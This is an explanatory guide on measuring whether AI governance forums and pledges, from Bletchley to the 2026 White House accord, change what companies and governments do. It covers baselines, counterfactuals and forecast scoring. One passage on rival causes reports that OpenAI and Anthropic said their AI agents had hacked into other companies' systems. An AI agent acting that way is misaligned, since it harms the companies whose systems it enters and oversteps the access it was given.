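# How to measure whether AI governance forums change what companies and governments do

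## What AI governance forums are and why their effects are hard to see

An AI governance forum is a gathering whose organisers want to influence government policy on artificial intelligence or the safety practices of the companies that build it. Examples include a summit of heads of government, a two-day debate at the United Nations and a private workshop for a few dozen specialists. Most forums cannot compel anyone to act, so any effect they have depends on what companies and governments later choose to do.

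People usually judge forums much sooner than that. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reviewed the summit two days after its declaration appeared. By then there were endorsements, voluntary commitments and investment announcements to report, but nobody could yet know whether any company would test its models differently as a result.

### The main kinds of forum

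The best-known forums belong to a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed a declaration there on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The United States and China both took part. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the British hosts also launched a scientific review of AI's risks and an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. At the second summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

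The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 was larger and had a wider agenda. Its closing text (AI Action Summit, 2025) records participants from over 100 countries, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it (Down To Earth, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026, where participants adopted a declaration that calls nearly all of its initiatives "voluntary" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Counts of the declaration's supporters differ because countries kept joining, with 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Geneva will host the next summit on 21–22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

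Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, meet every year to discuss many subjects, including AI. At their summit in Évian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, they had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies. The summit adopted nine declarations, and the G7 Research Group counted 14 commitments in the one on the safety of children online. The results of the lunch are harder to count. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the lunch to propose a US-led alliance that would set rules for AI, and that no binding outcome emerged.

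The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is newer and open to every member state. The UN General Assembly, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, for up to two days a year, with military AI outside its scope. The same resolution founded a scientific panel of 40 members, who present an annual report at the Dialogue. The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, by the figures in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds more than 60 ministers. (A briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, has all 193 member states at the table, so even attendance is worth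 checking.)

The Dialogue produces a summary written by its two chairs. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate its wording. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the chairs observed in Geneva. One is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, a statement that would be difficult to either comply with or violate. The second session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, has a somewhat firmer task, because its chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue continues.

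Companies also make pledges directly to a government. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House's voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a roundtable with President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Other forums meet in private. Diplomats use the name "Track 2" for informal talks among academics, former officials and others outside government, who can explore subjects that their governments will not discuss in public. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) gives the example of recurring talks between American and Chinese experts, including a round in Thailand in 2024, some of which have used simulations to work through military and safety scenarios. Serving officials and company staff also hold closed meetings. Many of these follow the Chatham House rule, under which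 participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. The briefing by Tanner and colleagues was for one such meeting, on 23 July 2026, and their published account of the discussion names no speakers.

### From output to outcome to lower risk

An *output* is what a forum produces, such as a declaration, a pledge or a report. An *outcome* is a later change in practice that the organisers hoped for. *Practice* means what a company or government does, as distinct from what it says or publishes. Outcomes matter because they serve a further goal, which for a safety forum is a lower risk of serious harm.

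The output of the Seoul summit was a set of promises from sixteen companies. The safety framework that one of those companies later published was another document. An outcome occurs when the company's staff delay or alter a model because of a test they would not otherwise have run. This reduces the risk only if the test detects the danger, the remedy works, and no competitor soon releases an equally dangerous model.

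Some commitments take more steps to have an effect. At the New Delhi summit, companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems, to help policymakers understand AI's effects on jobs and productivity. A company can publish every figure it promised without changing any policy, because officials must also read the figures and decide differently as a result.

Evaluators can rarely trace a forum's effects all the way to reduced harm. The harms of most concern at safety forums are rare or have never happened, so counting disasters before and after a summit would not show whether it had any effect. It is more practical to measure outcomes, meaning changes in what companies and governments do, and to argue separately, from what engineers know about testing or security, that those changes make harm less likely.

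### Compliance and attribution

A *commitment* is a stated promise to act, and a *signatory* is a company or government that has accepted one. *Compliance* means that the signatory did what the commitment requires, whatever its reason. *Attribution* means establishing how much of a change the forum caused. It depends on the *counterfactual*: what would have happened had the forum not taken place. The effect of the forum is the difference between the two:

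effect = practice observed − practice in the counterfactual

Fernhill, an invented AI company, releases one new model each quarter. In January its board decides to have an outside team test every new model from October, because its largest customer, a bank, insists on it. In May its chief executive attends a summit and signs a pledge to begin outside testing by the end of the year. Testing begins in October. Fernhill has fully kept its pledge, but the summit had no effect on the company, because the same tests would have started on the same day without it.

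Small changes to the story separate the two measures further. If the pledge led Fernhill to start testing in July, the summit added one quarter of testing, which covers one model. Suppose instead that the board had no plan, the chief executive promised to have all four of the year's models tested, and the company had only two tested. Fernhill then broke its promise, but the summit caused both tests. The case is harder to judge if the bank drops its demand in August and the board continues only because the company has signed. An evaluator who knew only that the plan existed before the summit would conclude that the summit had no effect, even though the programme would have ended without it.

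That last kind of effect matters for real forums. Before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that locking in earlier commitments might be more important than strengthening them. If they were right, much of what a summit achieves will look like no change, because companies will keep doing what they already did.

### How a forum could change practice

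A promise to publish a document by a deadline is the easiest route to follow, because the promise and the document are both public. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit nine months later, and in November 2024 the UK's institute and GovAI, a research centre, held a conference where companies gave updates on their work. A deadline helps a company's safety staff ask for time and money, and lets outsiders know when to check whether the document has been published.

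A forum can also lead to a new institution. By the time of the Paris summit, the first safety institutes had grown into a network of ten members, according to Dennis and colleagues. An institute can affect practice for years after a summit ends, and it leaves a record of founding papers, budgets and test results. But those records cannot show whether Britain would have founded its institute without a summit where it could announce it.

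A forum's influence is perhaps easiest to see when a later law copies its text, because anyone can compare the two documents. The scientific review that began at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Participants in the July 2026 dialogue observed that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. They also discussed California's SB 53, a state law under which AI developers report safety incidents. Its reporting provisions draw on both the international report and a report by California's own experts. Even where the wording matches, that does not prove that legislators would have passed a weaker law without the international report.

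A change in agenda is public but harder to interpret. Speeches, programmes and communiqués record which subjects governments take up and which they drop. The G7, for example, has a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, through which AI developers report on their risk management. Ministers updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention it. An agenda can also move away from safety. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris.

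Shared information and personal contacts leave the least evidence. A report may be public, but there is usually no public record of an engineer reading it and adding a test. If a regulator meets a company's head of safety over dinner and calls her during an emergency a year later, their memories may be the only record. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that participants in New Delhi discussed many risks with great urgency in the corridors, but that these risks did not reach the official text. An evaluator who works only from published documents will therefore tend to overrate pledges and institutions and underrate conversation.

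### Late effects, few actors and many causes

The effects of forums arrive late. The Seoul summit's first deadline came nine months after the summit and concerned only publication. The wording that experts were tracing through Chinese and Californian law in July 2026 came from a process that began at Bletchley more than two and a half years earlier.

There are also few actors to study. If one of the sixteen Seoul signatories changes its mind about complying, the compliance rate shifts by about six percentage points. Among the six companies that signed the White House pledge, it shifts by about seventeen. A researcher studying a school programme can average over thousands of pupils, so chance events in individual lives cancel out. With six companies, one resignation or one lost contract can look like a trend. There are more governments than that, but only a few of them matter most for advanced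 AI. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

Several causes also act at once, which can make evaluation much harder, as the summer of 2026 shows. Suppose that in October 2026 an AI company began giving a government body longer access to its models before release. The table lists events from the preceding months that could have contributed. Most of the dates come from Tanner and colleagues, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models comes from *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). The last column is conjecture that an evaluator would have to test.

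| 2026 | Event | Possible link to earlier access |
|---|---|---|
| May | A US government testing centre announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release | The company has signed such an agreement, or wants the same standing as rivals that have |
| 2 June | A US executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of access before release | The company joins the scheme |
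| Mid-June | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models after a US order bars non-Americans from using them | The company hopes to avoid a similar order |
| 15–17 June | G7 summit, Évian | A leader asks for access at the lunch |
| 25–26 June | Summit of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on technology supply chains, in Washington | Allied governments want assurances about American models |
| 6–7 July | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | The scientific panel warns that methods of controlling AI lag behind its abilities |
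| 17–20 July | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Competition with China draws the company closer to its own government |
| 2 August | Transparency rules of the EU's AI Act take effect | New paperwork makes test results easier to share |
| September | White House pledge | The company has just made a public promise on safety |

An evaluator who compared the company's practice in May and October could credit the whole change to the Évian meeting. A second evaluator could use the same method to credit all of it to the Geneva meeting, and the organisers of both meetings could report the same decision as a success.

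The details of the access can help identify its likely cause. If it lasts 30 days and goes to the agencies that run the June scheme, the executive order is a more likely cause than the Geneva Dialogue, since none of the chairs' four areas of convergence concerns access to models. But the possible causes were not independent. Euronews (2026) reported that the American block on Anthropic's models "loomed large" in the leaders' lunch at Évian, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the companies signed the White House pledge as calls for tighter controls mounted. The block might have given the company its motive, the executive order a ready-made procedure, and the pledge a reason to act in October rather than the following spring. If the company would have acted only with all three in place, no percentage split of the credit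 would be correct.

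## Before the forum: stating the expected change and recording the starting point

An evaluator who starts work after a forum already knows some of what happened next, and may be tempted to pick out the changes that occurred and credit the forum with them. Organisers can guard against this by writing down what they expect to change and recording how companies and governments behave before the forum meets. Evaluators call the written expectation a *theory of change*, an account of the steps by which an activity should lead to its intended result.

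### Stating the expected change

A theory of change for a forum should state who will change, in what practice, by what date and through which route, and what evidence would count against an effect. Suppose the organisers of a private workshop hope to "strengthen pre-deployment access", which means letting a government body test a model before its release. That goal is too vague for anyone to tell a year later whether they succeeded. They could instead name the four companies whose staff will attend, and predict that within 18 months these companies will give government testers an average of at least 20 days with each new flagship model, up from 10. The route might be that the testers show the companies' safety staff which tests were dropped for lack of time, the staff take the list to their executives, and the executives agree to longer access.

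An evaluator can check whether each step of this route failed. If the testers never presented their list, or no one raised it inside the companies, then longer access probably had another cause. If two of the four companies had signed longer contracts a month before the workshop, the organisers cannot count those two as results of the workshop. Agreeing on these tests in advance matters because organisers can later describe almost any result as a success. They can credit the workshop if access lengthens and say it prevented a cut if access stays the same. A workshop may well prevent a cut, but organisers who expect this should write down beforehand which cut they fear and why.

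Promises need similar treatment. Suppose Fernhill, the invented AI company, promises to "have its models independently tested". An evaluator can turn this into a question with a date: will an independent organisation test each flagship model that Fernhill releases in 2027 before the model comes out?

Writing the rule for deciding the answer takes more work than writing the question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a starting definition of "independent", which is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Since companies often pay their auditors, the rule also needs a limit on those payments, such as a tenth of the auditor's yearly income. "Test" could mean at least ten working days of direct access to the model. The rule must also cover awkward cases. If Fernhill releases no flagship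 model in 2027, the question is void, so that the company doesn't get a "yes" for doing nothing. If Fernhill publishes nothing about its testing, the answer is "unknown" until someone has asked the company. Two people can try the rule separately on the previous year's releases. If they disagree, the wording needs more work before anyone uses it to score a promise.

The organisers should then publish a dated copy of the plan. If the forum is private, they can file the copy with an outside body. They may have good reasons to change the plan later, but readers will be able to see what they changed.

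### Recording a baseline: company policies before Bletchley

A *baseline* is a record of practice before the forum that an evaluator compares with later practice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published something close to one for the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Five days before the summit, the UK government released a list of 42 best practices for companies that build frontier AI. Six companies released their own safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with the list.

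A group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it didn't meet. At least two people assigned or checked every score. The maximum was 84 points, and the points below are calculated from the percentages the group published.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Controls and audits of training data |
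| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Policy on scaling up capabilities |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Policy on scaling up capabilities |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Policy on scaling up capabilities |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | Security of models, prevention of misuse |

The totals are less useful than the 42 separate answers behind them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are one point apart, so scoring a single "maybe" differently could have tied them. The separate answers also show that only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling, an early form of safety framework that sets out how a company will add safeguards as its models become more capable. If an evaluator later finds such policies at all six companies, they will know that five were published after October 2023.

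The review also recorded some of the companies' plans. Google DeepMind was preparing its risk management for future models, OpenAI had announced a team to lead work on its policy, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished document. These details matter for judging whether the summit caused any later policies, because at least two of the five companies were already working on one before it opened.

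Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their spreadsheet, so a later team can repeat the exercise. Suppose new scorers give OpenAI 71 points, nine more than before. They can look up which practices account for the rise, but they should also score the 2023 policy again, without looking at the old marks. If they give it 66 points, four of the nine extra points come from more generous scoring and five from changes in the company's policy.

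The review has some weaknesses as a baseline for practice. The researchers scored what companies had written, and a company could leave out practices it followed or describe ones it didn't. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have read a section about training data as referring only to users' data. If it later answered the question as the government intended, its score would rise even if it handled data the same way. Scores on some practices also couldn't show improvement because every company already met them. All six met the practice of conducting research on AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested that its wording might be too broad.

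The date of the baseline also matters, because the summit had begun to affect what companies published before the researchers scored anything. The companies released these policies because the government hosting the summit had asked for them. If a company wrote a new rule in order to have something to report, the baseline includes that rule, and a comparison with that baseline will understate the summit's effect. A baseline from before the government's request would have avoided this problem.

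### Forecasting what would have happened anyway

Practice may already be changing before a forum takes place, so a baseline is a poor guide to what would have happened without the forum. An evaluator who assumed that OpenAI would never publish a scaling policy without the Bletchley summit would have ignored the team already working on one. To record how people expected practice to develop, an evaluator can ask a group of informed people before the forum for the probability that each company will meet a given standard by a given date, and keep their answers.

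An ordinary forecast made the day before a summit already includes whatever effect the forecasters expect the summit to have. An evaluator who wants to know what would happen without the summit has to ask about that directly. The evaluator can ask before organisers announce the forum, if anyone is thinking about evaluation that early, or can describe a cancellation that has nothing to do with AI: "Suppose that a fire closes the venue next week and nobody reschedules the meeting. What is the probability that Fernhill begins outside testing by December 2027?"

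*Conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event if another occurs, would be a misleading shortcut for estimating a pledge's effect. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a company starts outside testing if it signs the pledge, and the chance if it does not. But companies already willing or planning to act are more likely to sign, so the difference between the two estimates would reflect this *selection* as well as any effect of the pledge.

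In a hypothetical example, half of all AI companies are keen on outside testing and half are reluctant. Of the keen companies, 90% sign the pledge and 70% start testing. Of the reluctant ones, 10% sign and 20% start testing. The pledge has no effect on whether a company starts testing. Nine in ten signatories are keen, so a signatory has a 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% chance of starting testing. Only one in ten non-signatories is keen, so a non-signatory has a 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25% chance. Forecasters who understood these companies perfectly would report a gap of 40 percentage points, although the pledge changed nothing.

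The question about the fire avoids this bias because a fire does not depend on how keen a company is. But nobody can check the answer if the summit goes ahead. An evaluator can only test how well the same forecasters do on other questions.

#### Scoring the forecasters

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecaster's probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

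Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 30% and 60% to three events, and only the first happens:

Brier score = [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16

Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this forecaster did better than guessing, though only on three questions. Scores also depend a lot on how hard the questions are. A forecaster can easily score well by predicting that a summit will end with a declaration, but may still be bad at predicting whether a company will delay a model. The test questions should therefore resemble the ones the evaluation will rely on, and some should have answers within a few months.

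Few forecasters appear to have published predictions about the effects of AI summits and scored them afterwards, so there is little evidence on how accurate such forecasts usually are. If an expert forecasts a 30% chance of some change, an evaluator should treat that number as an informed opinion until the expert has a record of scored forecasts.

Forecasts are also useful for judging the evaluation. *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, proposes that researchers routinely collect predictions of their results before anyone knows them. One reason is that people who have seen a result tend to believe they expected it. Another is that journals and readers undervalue findings of no effect. If an evaluation found that a summit had no effect on testing, critics might call this obvious and organisers might call the study too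 weak. The finding would be more interesting if, a year earlier, fifty specialists had predicted on average that the summit would raise the share of tested models by 20 percentage points. The economists also expect predictions to help researchers design better studies. The organisers of a forum might, for instance, drop a session that nobody expects to change anything.

#### Why a forecast that rises is not an effect

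An organiser may ask the same forecasters again after the meeting. Suppose their average probability that Fernhill will start outside testing was 40% the day before and is 46% the day after. The rise of six percentage points measures what the forecasters learned at the meeting or from news of it. The meeting's effect on the chance of testing could be larger, smaller or negative, as the four cases below show. The "no meeting" column gives the chance that Fernhill would have started testing without the meeting, judged with everything the forecasters know afterwards.

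| What the forecasters learned | Day before | Day after | No meeting | Change in forecast | Effect of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill already had a plan to test | 40% | 46% | 46% | +6 | 0 |
| Fernhill signed a pledge that they had half expected | 40% | 46% | 25% | +6 | +21 |
| Fernhill signed a pledge that they had fully expected | 46% | 46% | 25% | 0 | +21 |
| The meeting did less damage than they had feared | 40% | 46% | 55% | +6 | −9 |

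Forecasters had given the half-expected pledge a 50% chance of being signed. They put the chance of testing at 46% with a pledge and 34% if the meeting ended without one, so their forecast before the signing was 40%. The signing removed their doubt about the pledge and raised the forecast to 46%. The relevant comparison is between that 46% and the 25% chance of testing had there been no meeting at all.

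Waiting for the outcome will not make the six-point figure useful evidence. Even if 46% is exactly the right probability, forecasting it instead of 40% improves the Brier score by only 0.0036 on average. An evaluator would need very many similar questions to detect that improvement, and even then would know only that forecasters had learned something true.

### A plan for the White House Joint Commitment

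Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House pledge, on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Duball reported that the White House did not announce any way to enforce the pledge. The pledge would be a good one to evaluate because it is short and has few signatories.

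The plan below illustrates what an evaluator could have written on 28 September. The expected change is that the six companies check their most capable models more thoroughly and act on what they find. The promise itself would lead to this change. Executives who have signed in public would give safety staff and outside auditors more authority, and directors would ask questions because they now expect reports.

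The four indicators come from the "four layers" of the agreement, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length.

| Layer | Question at each reading | Evidence needed for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Does the company monitor its newest frontier model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems, both in training and in use? | Dated records covering all eight combinations of danger and stage |
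| Internal team | Does a team check that these controls work, with the power to have problems fixed? | Written authority, plus a log of checks and repairs |
| Outside assessment | Has an independent auditor or evaluator finished an assessment of whether the controls work? | A report or signed summary giving its scope, dates and access |
| Board oversight | Has a committee of independent directors received reports from both the internal team and the outside assessor? | The committee's charter and minutes, or a company filing |

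The detail in the right-hand column is necessary because the signatories could otherwise decide for themselves what counts as compliance. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An evaluator cannot remove that freedom, but can hold all six companies to the same standard. The plan must also settle early which of Nvidia's models count as frontier models, since Nvidia mainly makes chips, and whether the relevant board for xAI is that of SpaceX.

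#### The three readings

A *reading* is a measurement of outcomes on a date fixed in advance. With six companies and four questions, each reading has 24 answers, and so does the baseline.

The six-month reading, on 29 March 2027, would mostly show whether the teams and committees exist and whether each company has hired an outside auditor. Hiring an auditor is only a *surrogate*, an early and easily observed measure that stands in for a later outcome. Each company should have had time to complete an assessment by the 12-month reading, on 29 September 2027, though the right *lag*, the time between forum and measurement, depends on how long audits take. The 24-month reading, on 29 September 2028, would show whether the work had continued after public attention faded. The evaluator should also ask then whether any company has delayed, altered or withdrawn a model because of a finding, since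 a company could answer "yes" to all four questions in the table without ever doing so.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies agreed on deadlines of their own, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists in full. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

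These tasks are easier than those in the September text. A company can form a team without giving it any power, and it can hire an auditor who has not yet assessed anything. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing, so an evaluator who replaced the September questions with the December ones could find full compliance in February 2027 before any assessment was complete. It would be better to keep the September questions and record the December deadlines separately.

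It is also unclear whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, while Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole accord as "nonbinding". LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so for now it seems safer to treat them as voluntary.

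#### Rival causes and evidence against an effect

An evaluator writing on 28 September could already have listed several other reasons for companies to strengthen their checks. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Duball described a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over one of these incidents, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about unpredictable legal claims. California had passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, about a year earlier, though according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state still had choices to make about how to implement it. Before the signing, Krywko's *Can independent AI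 auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* had already described independent auditors as an emerging part of plans to control frontier AI.

Given these rival explanations, the plan should state which findings would count against an effect. One would be that most of the new auditing contracts date from before 29 September. Another would be that staff cited the lawsuit or the California law when they asked for money for the contracts, and never mentioned the accord. A third would be that companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, made the same changes at the same time, although they might have been copying the signatories.

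The government's later actions are harder to classify. On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a task force of that name began work in October and told companies to report incidents. It also agreed the December deadlines. The task force's influence is part of the accord's effect if it exists because of the accord, but it is a rival cause if the administration would have created it after the hacking incidents anyway. An evaluator can report the result under both assumptions. A similar problem would arise if Congress turned the four layers into law before September 2028. Rugaber and colleagues quote a sentence in the accord that allows for this.

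Forecasts would help to judge the result. Suppose forecasters had said on 28 September that, without the accord, each of the six companies had a 30% chance of completing an outside assessment within a year. They would expect about two companies to do so. If five did, the accord would seem to deserve much of the credit, because five or more would do so only about 1% of the time if the companies acted independently. But a cause that affected all the companies at once could make that result more likely even without the accord.

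The companies may not act independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance of another serious hacking incident, and each company's chance of completing an assessment is 90% if it occurs and 15% if it doesn't. Each company's overall chance is still 30% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%), but the probability that at least five companies complete an assessment rises to about 18%. The evaluator should ask forecasters how many companies will complete an assessment, as well as asking about each company separately, and should record whether such an incident occurs.

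#### What is lost by starting after the signing

Evaluators can no longer carry out this plan as they could have on 28 September, and Anthropic's case illustrates the difficulty. On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The announcement mentions both the White House accord and the company's separate promise, made the same month, of stronger outside assessment. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

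If the indicator were "works with an outside evaluator", Anthropic would have met it before the signing and could show no improvement later. To answer the stricter question in the table, someone assessing the accord would have to check whether METR's earlier reviews assessed how well the company's controls worked. That part of the baseline may be recoverable. It is harder to find out what Anthropic would have done in October without the accord. On 28 September, an assessor could have asked Anthropic's staff which outside teams they planned to admit, how much access they would give and when. Staff who are asked the same question today already know what the company did and signed, and may misremember which came first.

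Other evidence survives in documents. Contracts and budget requests are dated, archives keep old versions of web pages, and Google, Meta and Nvidia describe their board committees in filings to shareholders. Informal monitoring inside a company may leave no such records, so the indicator on internal controls is likely to have the weakest baseline. Forecasts of what would happen without the accord are also compromised, because forecasters now know about the METR team, the task force and the deadlines. Forecasters can still make useful predictions for September 2027 and 2028, but an evaluator should label these as made after the signing.

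### A baseline still open: the Dumfries House Principles

There is still time to record most of this for a newer pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which several AI companies signed in early December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted the ten principles for developing AI after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. They include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping humans in control and protecting the environment. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles bind them.

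An evaluator could save the companies' current safety frameworks, model reports and environmental reports this month, and ask staff what they already plan to change in 2027. This baseline would be imperfect, because a company may have adjusted its plans during the negotiations, which began two months before the signing. But the signed text itself has had little time to affect anyone's work.

The choice of indicator matters because at least four of these companies also signed the White House accord. If Google completes an outside safety assessment in 2027, either pledge could be the cause. The White House text has no layer on the environment, so the environmental principle offers a better chance of separating the effects of the two pledges. A suitable question might be whether each company will publish, by 31 December 2027, how much electricity and water it used to train its newest flagship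 model. The evaluator would first check which companies already publish these figures, and ask forecasters how many more would start publishing them without the principles.

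## What early signals can and cannot tell

Many people want a verdict on a forum before even a six-month measurement is possible. Host governments report to their parliaments within weeks, and funders may have to decide quickly whether to pay for another meeting. At that stage they can see who came, who signed, what the declaration contains, how the press covered the event, how much money governments announced and whether participants were satisfied. Each of these signals could predict what companies and governments later do, but only under certain conditions.

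| Signal | What would have to be true for it to predict later practice |
|---|---|
| Number of signatories | Signing commits each signatory to something it was not already doing, and the signatories include those whose practice matters most |
| Wording of the declaration | The text names who will act, how and by when, and negotiators argued over it because they expected someone to check |
| Seniority of attendance | The visitors control the relevant staff and budgets, and came to settle that subject |
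| Press coverage | Reporters return to the story at the deadline, so that breaking a promise damages a reputation |
| Money announced | The money is new, has a named purpose and pays for the practice in question |
| Participants' satisfaction | People who valued the meeting change their work more than people who did not |

### Signatures, attendance and money in 2025 and 2026

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists aims that include promoting cooperation and making sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims don't require members to test a model or change a law. The signatures are good evidence of interest in a Chinese-led organisation, but weak evidence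 of how the signatories will govern AI. For example, Kazakhstan signed only three weeks after joining the US-led Pax Silica.

Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Chinese news report, names eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37. Ministers came for two of the eight, and diplomats already posted to China represented the other six. Members paying contributions or sending staff would be a stronger signal.

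Experts' impressions need checking too. A week after the first signing, speakers at a private meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had taken part. But AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the 29, about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's states.

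A missing signature can be just as hard to interpret. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity and paid too little attention to national security, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation. The US government still made testing agreements with three companies in May 2026, so its refusal did not mean that it would stop testing AI models. A refusal can predict what a government will do only if the government objected to the practice itself, and not to the wording, the host or some other part of the text.

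Leaders may attend forums for reasons unrelated to the agenda. *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, a dissertation on American presidents, argues that summits can give a president's approval ratings a small, short-lived boost. At the Geneva Dialogue, a senior adviser from the White House science office represented the United States at working level. That suggests the Dialogue was a low priority for Washington, but an adviser who runs a testing programme could do more to change practice than a president who attends briefly.

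Announcements of money are easier to check. On 1 July 2026, a few days after the Pax Silica summit, the US State Department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. Tanner and colleagues report that the money comes from an existing fund under the CHIPS Act, a US law that supports the semiconductor industry, so it isn't new. It is meant to pay for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports. An evaluator can later check whether the pilot took place, but even a successful pilot wouldn't be evidence that AI had become safer.

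The experts who met on 23 July also discussed the Geneva Dialogue, which had ended 16 days earlier. Several were fairly positive, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. These views are compatible, because a meeting can give more countries a voice without leading to any decisions. Participants also doubted that the UN General Assembly would produce anything substantive in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. This prediction is especially useful to an evaluator because it can be checked later.

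### How far a signal should change a judgement

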